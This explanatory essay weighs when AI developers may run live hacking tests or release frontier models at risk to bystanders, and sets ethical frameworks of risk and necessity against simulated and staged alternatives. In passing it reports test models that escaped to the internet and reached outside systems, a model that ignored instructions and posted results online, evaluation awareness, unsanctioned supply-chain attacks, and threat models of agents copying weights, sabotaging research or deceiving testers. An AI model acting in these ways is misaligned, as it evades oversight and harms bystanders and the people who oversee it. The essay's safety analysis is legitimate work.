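# When Is It Justified to Test or Release Frontier AI Models at Known Risk if a Slower, Safer Way Exists?

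## What makes a test or release risky, and what are the safer alternatives?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and a few outside organizations, test them to learn what they can do, and some of the tests put uninvolved people at risk. Suppose a developer wants to know how good its new model is at hacking. It could run the test this week on machines with an open internet connection and accept the risk that the model attacks somebody's real server. Or it could spend three months building a closed imitation of a company network and run the test there, where the model can't reach any real systems. The two tests would give much the same information. When, if ever, is the developer justified in running the quicker test?

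For real testers, the safer way is sometimes more expensive rather than slower. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described one such case in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier AI company dismissed the problem, saying its model could simply use the open internet to find new flaws.

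### Why testers switch safeguards off

An evaluation is a structured test in which testers give a model tasks and score what it does. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the main outside testers, concentrated at first on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from doing harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, a classifier (a separate filter that spots and blocks misuse), monitoring, or a limit on what the machine running the model can connect to.

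Testers often turn some of these off on purpose. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that an evaluation sets a lower bound on ability, since a model that completes a task can do at least that much. Even then, it is unclear how far the ability carries over to another setting. Testers learn much less from a failure, because a filter may have stopped the model or it may have lacked a tool, so they remove whatever might hold it back. AISI disabled the developers' classifiers to bring out the models' underlying abilities, and allowed internet access so that the models could work as a capable human attacker would, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

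Disabling a model's filters and connecting it to the internet are separate decisions, and they expose outsiders to very different degrees of risk. A model without filters can do little to outsiders if its environment is sealed. Connecting it to the outside makes the exercise a live test, meaning one in which the model can affect real people or real computer systems. In a simulated test, the model works in an imitation of the real setting, and the builders try to leave it no way to affect anything outside. They can get this wrong, as in a partner's hacking test described by OpenAI (2026), where the models had been told they had no internet access but a misconfiguration gave it to them.

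A developer that runs a live test imposes a risk on bystanders even if nothing goes wrong. A bystander is anyone exposed to the risk who neither takes part in the test nor helped create the danger.

### Four sources of exposure

Exposure can begin in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks by trial and error and training rewards the attempts that succeed, so the model is already running code and looking for shortcuts on real machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access by its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) to late May 2026, midway through training and well before the tests that made the news in July.

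Testing itself adds risk, because testers pick hard tasks and lower the safeguards. So does internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the most advanced systems will be used there first. This period can be long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in house from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. During such a period, a model may have access that no customer would get to the company's code, training machines and security controls. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" variants that lack the usual refusals, and hardly anyone outside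 the company can check any of this.

Public release exposes the most people to a model's risks, and some of the users it reaches will be malicious. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can shut it off later, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once other people have downloaded them.

In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the harm from AI models before release to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers.

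### METR's argument about harm before release

A powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still in its maker's data centre. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this concern before the incidents occurred. Most safety policies at the time centred on testing a model shortly before its launch. METR observed that this approach suits products whose main risk is to the consumer. Manufacturers can crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards just before selling them because few people are in danger until then.

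METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves could take the weights, or the methods behind them, and build on them without the developer's safeguards. Employees could misuse the model for their own ends. Or an agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it, and sabotage research, copy its weights elsewhere or persuade people to help it. A test in the last weeks before launch does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent anything staff or agents have already done. The risk of theft is also the hardest to reverse. A company can end the risk of internal misuse if it stops using the model, but someone can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

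METR wanted to keep testing before release, which it thought probably necessary but insufficient on its own. It also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast a model's abilities before training it, and invest more in security, monitoring and disclosure.

In early 2025, this argument rested largely on reasoning about what could happen. In the 2026 breaches, models under test reached other organisations' systems, which is fairly direct evidence of the risk from agents but much weaker evidence of the risks from thieves and rogue employees. METR has since tried to measure the danger from inside a company. Wiblin (2026) recounts how a red-teamer, someone who plays the attacker, spent three weeks at Anthropic working out how a hostile version of its model Claude might launch an unauthorised deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose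 About Internal Deployments?* (2026) builds on the same concern and recommends that developers report specific facts about the models they use in house.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, goes further than METR did. He wrote in a post that Axios quoted that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". That seems too strong for harms that need many users, such as widespread fraud. Still, delaying a launch removes only part of the risk if the company's own staff and automated systems keep using the model.

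### The safer alternatives and what they cost

There are at least five safer alternatives, meaning available ways to get the same or similar information with less expected harm, though usually more slowly.

Simulated tests are the obvious substitute for live ones. For hacking, testers use cyber ranges, which are imitation networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a mock corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, including reconnaissance, credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering. These tests are slow to prepare. AISI said its early evaluation suites, which covered hacking among other dangers, took thousands of hours of work. The tests can also require a lot of compute. Token budgets for The Last Ones go up to 100 million (a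 token is a fragment of text), and AISI warned in July 2026 that evaluations with smaller budgets risk underestimating what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The other drawback is a lack of realism. A static range has no defenders, so it is easier to attack than a real company's network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports an experiment that added AI defenders. The researchers found the scenarios on their open-source platform limited in complexity compared with real corporate or military networks, so they turned to unpublished scenarios from a commercial supplier. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and change its behaviour. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was flagged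 for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as its predecessor, but OpenAI named evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests show. Simulations still catch bad behaviour. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra, in simulation, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Another option is to study a weaker model, or one that researchers train specifically to have the trait they want to study. METR's proposal to forecast abilities from existing models is similar. Studying such a model can be fairly quick, and a model that cannot do much damage needs less containment. The weakness is that a stronger model may do things that the weaker one showed no sign of doing.

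When a question is about people, testers can work with consenting participants. Delaney and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic gave participants a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview for a virology task and compared them with others who used an older model or no model. Trials like this take time to recruit for and supervise, and they show how people behave under observation. Participants can also consent only to risks to themselves, not to risks to others whom dangerous knowledge might later reach.

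In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a few users or limits its functions, then widens access as evidence comes in. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the possible forms. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it had no plans to sell the model generally. The developer gives up revenue and learns more slowly. Its evidence also comes from an unusual group, since hand-picked security firms will not use a model as the public or a criminal would.

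The last option is to wait until the safeguards are better. OpenAI did this with an internal model that had ignored its instructions, got onto the internet and posted benchmark results publicly. The company took the model out of use, improved the safeguards and then resumed using it internally. An employee quoted by Transformer acknowledged that this had slowed the company's research. Waiting doesn't make a test less realistic, because the developer can still run the same test later, but it takes time, and the developer learns nothing new from the model in the meantime.

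### What the risk is for

Developers run risky tests or release models early for several purposes, which discussions often confuse. One is to find faults, which helps only if someone then fixes them. Another is to measure capability. The value of that information is the expected gain from the decisions the result would change. OpenAI said it ran its July 2026 hacking evaluations for this second purpose, to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need at launch.

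The remaining purpose is money or prestige. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers considered whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected public release. The pressures towards openness that participants named included the need to earn money from new capabilities and a culture of boasting about them. Neither motive is shameful. A launch that brings in revenue may well reveal faults too, but that does not make the revenue a safety benefit.

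Only the benefits that depend on taking a risk can justify it. The hacking test in the opening example may be very useful, but the developer would get most of that usefulness from running it on the closed network. The open connection saves three months and perhaps makes the test more realistic, so the case for exposing bystanders depends on how valuable those gains are. They could be very valuable if the early result would stop other people from relying on a dangerous model in the meantime. If the developer is hurrying to meet a launch date, the gain is mainly revenue.

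### Necessity, success and proportionality

Three conditions help to sort such cases. They come from the ethics of defensive force, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) surveys.

Under the necessity condition, a developer may not take the riskier route if a less harmful one would work nearly as well. If the safer route takes three months longer, that delay is a reason to run the live test only to the extent that something important depends on those months.

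The success condition requires the risky act to have at least a reasonable prospect of achieving the purpose that is supposed to justify it. A live test fails this condition if nobody will act on the result.

A test is proportionate only if, compared with running no test, it does enough good to justify the harm it risks. Harm to bystanders counts most in this comparison, so a test can be the least harmful way to learn something and still be wrong to run.

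## When may a developer expose people to a risk they have not accepted?

The necessity, success and proportionality conditions rest on the assumption that a developer may sometimes put strangers at risk if it has a good enough reason. Philosophers disagree about which reasons are good enough, so the same test can be acceptable under one theory and clearly wrong under another.

Suppose the developer could run the hacking test this week on an open connection, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model breaks into the computers of a medical clinic. It could be any of the 10,000 clinics within the model's reach, and none of them knows about the test or the risk. The clinic would lose its records for a week, and the damage, including harm to patients, would come to $2 million. Using a closed network would take three months longer but put nobody outside at risk. Having the result three months earlier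 would be worth $30,000.

### Expected value

The simplest approach is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and compare the total with the benefit. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of $2 million in damage is an expected harm of $2,000. If the gain is $30,000, the developer should go ahead under this approach.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, grants that choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths works fairly well when the same kind of decision comes up many times. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, about 100 more people will actually die each year if belts are optional. But Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by expected deaths when a choice comes up only once. Suppose one option has a 0.001 chance of killing 50 people and another has a 0.1 chance of killing one.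 The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can know in advance which option will kill fewer people.

He also objects that the method ignores who bears the risk. His example is a factory in Sweden whose pollution endangers its neighbours. The neighbours bear all of the health risk and get a much smaller share of the money, but the sum is still positive because the country as a whole gains more than they lose. The same objection applies to the live test, because its expected value is the same whether the $30,000 goes to the clinics or to the developer's shareholders.

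Real developers rarely know that a risk is 1 in 1,000. Hansson describes searching for mislaid ammunition, checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, but if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would say no. That seems right, and it applies to engineers who "know" that a test environment has no route to the internet. They may be confident enough to plan the week's work but not to run a model there that can break into hospitals' computer systems.

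### Rights against risk

One remedy is to give each person a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, but if that right were absolute, it would forbid ordinary activities. The philosopher Smith calls the claim that people have this right the Risk Thesis, and points out that even making toast puts others at some risk. Hansson gives the example of driving, which slightly raises other people's chance of dying in an accident. An absolute right would forbid the live test, but it would also forbid the closed one, because staff put others at some risk when they travel to work.

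It is difficult to justify letting the right against being put at risk lapse when the probability of harm is small enough. As Hansson recounts, Robert Nozick noted that people who take rights seriously hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If they accept no lower limit on the size of a harm, it is hard to see how their theory could supply one for its probability, so any cut-off would have to come from outside the theory.

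Hansson therefore holds that the right exists but can be overridden, and asks what could override it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two accounts for the case of driving. Jeff McMahan considers a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car and endangers a pedestrian. She did nothing blameworthy, but she chose to drive knowing it was risky, so he thinks that she, not the pedestrian, should bear the harm if somebody must. Jonathan Quong thinks that allowing prudent driving does so much good overall that we have no right to have others refrain from it.

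A developer might prefer Quong's account, but that account depends heavily on the risk-taker being prudent. The developer in the example has a safe route and doesn't want to wait for it, which is closer to driving with worn brakes to avoid waiting months for a repair.

### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson develops his own answer by proposing and revising rules. Allowing a risk whenever someone gains more than the victim stands to lose brings back the problem of the Swedish factory. Allowing it only when the exposed person gains more than she stands to lose would stop nearly all traffic, because other people's driving mostly doesn't benefit her. But she does benefit from a system in which everyone may drive, and Hansson extends this idea to exchanges of different risks. For example, two people might each live near a factory that makes something the other uses.

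A system of risk-taking can work to everyone's advantage and still be unjust. For example, a society could put all its dangerous work on a lower class whose members are only marginally better off than they would be outside society. Hansson's final rule is therefore that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this a preliminary proposal that needs more detail.

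It is hard to see how the live test belongs to such a system at present. The clinics can't impose similar risks on the developer, and they may never use its products. They could benefit indirectly if early results lead to safer models or if the developer tells them about the weaknesses it finds. A system that gave the clinics a fair share of the benefits might require every developer to follow the same precautions, share security findings for free and pay into a fund for victims. Some live tests could be justified under those arrangements. A developer does not meet Hansson's condition merely by saying that society benefits from AI, because the exposed person must herself get a fair share.

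### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualism, associated with T. M. Scanlon, also starts from the individual. It holds that an action is right if it is allowed by a principle that no single person could reasonably reject. Small complaints never add up to outweigh a big one, so a contractualist looks for the option that leaves the worst-placed person with the least to complain about. That option is harder to identify when nobody knows who the worst-placed person will be.

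Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) argues for judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (the "ex ante" view). Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes Frick's main example before attacking the view. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because it doesn't work.

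Suppose that for one child, Ann, a life in full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The risky vaccine gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same reasoning holds for every other child, and if a child dies, the doctors can tell the parents that they did what was best for that child at the time. But someone judging by final outcomes (the "ex post" view) would point out that about 1,000 children will die, and that a dead child has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On that view, the doctors should choose the option that leaves each of the million children with a paralysed leg.

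Frick's answer looks much better here, but Rüger has a case that makes it look worse. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, only one of which isn't bulletproof, and forces you to choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the weak box, the hostage inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the glass stops the bullets but the hostages inside are disfigured, which leaves each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in which, and each hostage's prospects come to about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. By Frick's method, you should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box, because that option gives every hostage better prospects. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference, and he concludes that contractualists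 should judge by outcomes, with suitable amendments.

The two methods also give different answers in the clinic case. Before the test, each clinic has a 1 in 10 million chance of a $2 million loss, which is an expected loss of 20 cents. Anyone who would lose more than 20 cents' worth by waiting has a stronger complaint than any clinic, so if we judge by prospects, the developer can probably go ahead. If we judge by outcomes, the verdict on a single test is unclear, because one clinic could lose its records for a modest saving in time, but the test will most likely hurt nobody. The objection to a policy of running such tests is stronger, because after 1,000 of them the chance of at least one break-in is about 63%, and whoever suffers it will have a serious complaint.

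Every child in the vaccine case gains from the gamble, but the clinics only lose by it, even if the loss is tiny, so the developer cannot tell the unlucky clinic that it acted in the clinic's own interest. Frick's most persuasive argument therefore does not apply to the typical live test. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view faces another difficulty because it cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should get reasonable compensation. If the risk was justifiable to everyone beforehand, it is not obvious what the unlucky clinic could claim afterwards. Most people think the developer owes it something, which counts somewhat against judging by prospects alone.

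### Why the ethics of defence carries over only in part

The ethics of defence also covers harming people against their will, but its central case is a poor match for testing an AI model. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a jealous man is trying to murder someone who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. On the usual view, the attacker is liable to this harm, meaning that he has no right against it in the circumstances. He also has no grounds for complaint and no claim to compensation.

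The clinic is a bystander and has attacked nobody, so the developer cannot say that the clinic has lost its right. The developer needs a lesser-evil justification, which overrides somebody's right for the sake of a much greater good. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think that the engineer may turn it, although the workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed.

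Because the right survives, it still has effects. The good has to exceed the harm substantially, so a small net gain will not do. Afterwards, the person who caused the harm owes compensation. Some philosophers also hold that the victim may fight back even though the act was justified, which would mean, for the clinic, that its staff may block the model and wreck the test without doing anything wrong. (They would do that anyway, and hardly anyone would blame them.)

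The necessity condition still applies to developers and is, if anything, stricter. If we expect a person defending himself against a murderer to use no more force than he needs, we should expect at least as much restraint from a company testing a product near people who have done nothing wrong. The success condition also applies, because a test that achieves nothing produces no greater good to weigh against the risk.

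For the clinics, the expected good is 15 times the expected harm, but it matters what the $30,000 of good consists of. If it is the value of fixing a weakness before criminals use it, the developer could begin to argue that taking the risk is the lesser evil. The trolley analogy fails if the $30,000 is revenue from an earlier launch, because the engineer doesn't profit from diverting the trolley. Hansson makes a similar point about risking someone else's life to earn a fortune for yourself.

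Compensation can't replace consent. A company should set money aside for victims, but doing so doesn't give it permission to put people at risk. If it did, the richest developers could run whatever tests they liked. The company also can't compensate a patient who dies because her records were missing.

### Häggström's taxi

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies the ethics of risk to the release of frontier models. He imagines you in a taxi with your two closest family members as a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. You would of course say no if the driver asked whether to try to jump the gap, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that would kill everyone in the car.

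Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. As with the taxi, the choice offers a benefit and a small chance of something incomparably worse, in this case an AI that takes control from humans and possibly kills everyone. Häggström admits three differences. The taxi passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new model. Both the possible benefit and the possible harm are much larger with GPT-5. The driver also asked his passenger, whereas Altman had not asked the people he would put at risk. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

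That is convincing about the missing odds and permission, but less so about the stakes, because a highly useful product for many millions of customers is worth far more than five minutes. Häggström replies that the possible loss, eight billion lives, has grown too.

Häggström finds a precedent in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists had wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 struck Häggström as eerily similar, because it judged that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources, then called for further research. However, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* (AGI is AI that can do most things a human can)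 that the Trinity calculations had ruled out such a fire beyond reasonable doubt, so he could imagine accepting the test. If the evidence had been much weaker, he would have opposed it, and he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom was likely too high.

Both of them put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Häggström judges the current danger of extinction to be well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others will contest this, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their evaluations can show this, because no finite set of tests covers everything users will try, and the results are trustworthy only if the model isn't deceiving its testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. He concludes that the whole procedure is, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far,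 because simulated tests have caught problems, but they seldom show that a model is safe, which is what the burden of proof requires.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of human extinction we would accept from AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2%, so he would not consider a lower risk reason enough to halt AI development. He argues that other things also threaten us and that AI may save us from some of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related point, that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds AI.

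Häggström doesn't give his own figure for acceptable risk, but he places it far below his estimate of the present risk and far above 10⁻³⁰, a chance smaller than the risk to the world from crossing the street. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone makes him hesitate, because with eight billion people alive it means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he won't base a prohibition on that calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions that decision theorists have not resolved.

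His warning about accumulation needs less theory. Suppose 2% were acceptable for GPT-5. Then presumably it would also be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- after 10 releases, 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82
- after 34 releases, 0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.503
- after 35 releases, 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493

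Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, so nobody should reuse it as an allowance for each model. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the 35th. Spread evenly over 35 releases, a total of 2% leaves each release with about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

Independence between releases is a strong assumption. If models are safe or dangerous for a shared reason, such as whether present training methods can instil decent goals at all, then surviving the early releases makes it more likely that later ones are safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. If the shared reason fully determines the outcome, the total risk stays at 2%. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release could rise. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that same month without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, since at 2% per release we would expect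 that outcome 98 times out of 100.

### When the harm is limited

Most live tests don't threaten extinction, and the taxi argument changes a lot when the worst outcome is a break-in. Suppose the driver's shortcut has a 1% chance of scraping a stranger's parked car. If he is insured, will leave a note and is taking somebody to hospital, he should probably take it. If he only wants to get to lunch sooner, he shouldn't, though we'd think him inconsiderate rather than insane if he did.

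The risk of a break-in accumulates over repeated tests just as the risk of extinction does. At a 2% chance per test, 35 tests give a 51% chance of at least one break-in, with 0.7 expected. But extinction can happen only once, while a break-in leaves people around to repair the damage, pay for it and change how they run the next test. Averaging over many decisions therefore makes sense again, which was Hansson's condition for relying on expected value, and a tolerable rate of break-ins is at least conceivable.

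The developer still bears the burden of proof after this change, and the people exposed still have not given permission. A developer that cannot say how likely its model is to reach a clinic cannot justifiably claim that the risk is small. It also has to show that the harm would be limited. The harm from taking down one clinic's records is limited, but the harm from malicious code that copies itself to other machines may not be. More of Häggström's original argument applies as the worst case gets closer to harm that nobody can stop or repair.

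### Whose consent?

Researchers running a trial can avoid exposing participants to a risk they have not accepted by asking each of them first. Anyone who refuses stays out, and the trial continues with the others. The rules for medical research rely heavily on this. It works because refusing protects the person who refuses and places very little burden on everyone else.

The clinics cannot stay out in that way. The developer doesn't know which of the 10,000 its model might reach, so it would have to ask all of them and drop the test if any refused. According to Hansson, if everyone had such a veto, you could stop me from driving, I could stop you from heating your house with coal, and we would end up in "a society of stalemates". Häggström relays the dilemma that this veto would have halted most technical progress, but without it some people bear the consequences of a project they never agreed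 to.

Philosophers sometimes fall back on hypothetical consent and ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this settles anything, because reasonable people follow different rules for dealing with risk and no one has shown that they would converge. Hypothetical consent is also convenient for a developer, who can imagine what clinics would accept instead of asking them.

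Häggström prefers collective consent through democracy. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and he says we have nothing of the kind. An election seems a proportionate way to decide whether to release a model that could transform or end society, but it is far too large a process for approving a single hacking test.

A smaller instrument would be a public rule, set in advance, on how much risk a developer may impose. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It proposes that a public authority openly choose an acceptable probability of failure, as a value judgement, and that engineers then check whether a system meets it. Aviation already does this for critical functions such as flight control, which may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹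 per hour. The checking is the weak part here, because the paper's method measures how often a system errs under random disturbances. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and it wouldn't show how likely an agent is to try to escape. The proposal that a public body choose the limit doesn't depend on that method.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want developers, governments, researchers and civil society to deliberate over risk thresholds together, and to include a margin of safety because the estimates are so uncertain. They favour an "affirmative safety" approach, in which a developer has to make the case that it is below the threshold. Häggström would also put the burden of proof on the developer.

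Under a rule of this kind, a clinic has a say, knows the limits and can help to change them. This falls short of consent in the medical sense, because a clinic that voted against the rule is still subject to it. A model on the open internet can also reach clinics in countries whose voters had no part in the decision. Saunders asks decision-makers to seek as broad and legitimate an authority as circumstances allow, ideally including people abroad, and at a minimum to involve people without a conflict of interest. He also argues that a company can consult the public without giving away secrets, by asking about hypothetical situations long before it faces one.

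### A tenfold margin

Saunders also argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He writes that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms don't justify the risk, but benefits perhaps ten times as large could, provided the people making the estimates are confident that they aren't off by a factor of ten. He wants them to assess benefits and harms with equal rigour, including harms to outsiders, and wants independent reviewers to look for bias.

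The live test passes on the original numbers because its benefits are 15 times the expected harm. If the developer has misjudged its sandbox and the chance of a break-in is actually 1 in 100, the expected harm rises to $20,000 and the benefits are only one and a half times as large. This single plausible mistake removes nearly the whole margin, and the developer could not detect it from its own spreadsheet.

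Saunders's margin guards against miscalculation, so better evidence could shrink it. A lesser-evil justification requires a surplus for a different reason, the clinic's right, and that surplus would still be needed if every number were correct. A careful developer needs to allow for both, which suggests that a ratio of ten may be too low when the estimates are poor and the victims are bystanders.

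Critics object that a tenfold margin would stop responsible developers from doing much. Developers who honestly count every harm will seldom find benefits ten times as large, while careless or self-serving ones will claim to find them whenever they need to. The margin could then slow down the developers we would most like to be in front. (Whether a developer can justify a risk because others are pressing ahead is a separate question.) The rule is also more workable when it covers only harms that follow fairly directly from the developer's own act, because almost nothing will pass if a developer must count every distant consequence of its work.

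The objection is partly right, because the number ten is arbitrary and a ratio between two guesses can seem more precise than it is. One alternative is to require high confidence, say 95%, that the test does more good than harm after allowing for the developer's bias. Another is to rely less on the ratio and more on how many people without a stake in the result have studied the case and whether they broadly agree.

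But the objection that this rule would be crippling is weakest where a safer alternative exists. A developer that cannot show a wide margin for the open connection can still test if it builds the closed network and waits three months. The rule would be crippling only if that delay did serious harm, and in that case avoiding the harm would already count as a benefit in the calculation.

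## When is the riskier test necessary?

Delay does the most harm when people already rely on a faulty model. Suppose a model that many hospitals use gets some drug doses wrong, and nobody knows why. The developer can look for the cause with a quick test that might damage outsiders' computers, or with a slow one that almost certainly won't. While the slow test runs, more patients get the wrong dose. Either choice puts somebody at risk, so telling the developer to pick the safe test isn't enough.

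People defending themselves face the same trade-off when the gentler way of stopping an attacker is also less likely to work. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, argues that the usual account of necessity fails in these cases. His alternative account applies to testing with few changes.

### Why the least harmful way is sometimes the wrong one

On the usual account, harming an attacker is necessary if you cannot avert the threat by harming her less. If you can save your life either by killing her or by breaking her leg, you must break her leg.

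Lazar first argues that the account must cover harm to everyone, not just to the attacker. Suppose shooting an attacker in the arm or the leg would stop her equally well and hurt her equally badly, but the leg shot might also hit a bystander. The leg shot is then unnecessary, even though it is no worse for the attacker. But the account can't count everyone's harm equally, or you would have to risk hitting the bystander whenever that lowered the total harm even slightly. Lazar therefore uses morally weighted harm, in which harm to a bystander counts for more than the same harm to an attacker.

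A harder problem is that some methods are more likely to work than others. Suppose you can shoot the attacker dead, which gives you a 0.9 chance of survival, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, which gives you a 0.5 chance. Both could work and disarming her does less harm, so on the usual account you must disarm her. You would have to do so even if it gave you only a 0.1 chance. As long as the milder method could work, the account gives no weight to how much it lowers your chance of survival.

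Lazar tries several repairs. One is to consider only methods with a reasonable chance of success, but any figure for "reasonable" is arbitrary. Another is to let you seek the best chance you can get without doing disproportionate harm, and then require the least harmful way of getting it. But then you could kill an attacker even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance of working and killing her raised that only to 0.9. You could also shoot an attacker who would use a bystander as a shield, however little that improved your own chances. Requiring only a "similar" chance of success doesn't help much either, because somebody has to set a cut-off for "similar", and the same objections apply there.

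He concludes that no threshold works and that you have to compare the options two at a time. A harmful option is necessary if, compared with each less harmful one, the extra harm it averts justifies the extra harm it risks. In the example, you have to decide whether an extra 0.4 chance of staying alive justifies killing the attacker instead of breaking her rib. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which killing the attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving you. Killing her seems necessary if breaking her arm has a 0.1 chance of saving you, but perhaps not if that chance is 0.7.

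Lazar illustrates the comparison with pairs of numbers, in which the first is the weighted harm an option risks and the second is the weighted harm it averts. If the options are [10, 10] and [11, 10], the second is unnecessary because it risks one more unit of harm without averting any more. If the options are [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second is also unnecessary, because it risks five more units of harm to avert only four more.

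More than one option can meet the necessity condition. Suppose someone is trying to kill you, and you could shoot her, behead her with a sword or disarm her. Shooting is the most likely to work, and the other two are equally likely to work. Beheading fails the condition because disarming her works just as well and does less harm. Shooting can meet it because it is more likely to work, and disarming meets it because it is much better than letting her kill you. You may then choose either shooting or disarming. Similarly, a developer may run a risky test that meets the condition, but it may also choose the safer one.

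### Judging by the evidence at the time

Lazar judges whether force was necessary by what a reasonable person could have concluded from the evidence available to the defender, rather than by all the facts. Suppose you shoot an attacker, with no way of knowing that a hidden button under your desk would have raised a barrier between you. The shooting was necessary by Lazar's standard, though unnecessary given all the facts. He argues that judging by all the facts would rule out almost all lethal self-defence, because there is nearly always some spot where a bullet would disable an attacker without killing her, if only the defender knew where.

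His standard doesn't excuse people who are merely lucky. If you throw a grenade at an attacker standing next to a bystander when you could have used a rifle, you take an unnecessary risk, even if by luck both survive. Likewise, a developer can't show that a live test was necessary by pointing out that nobody got hurt.

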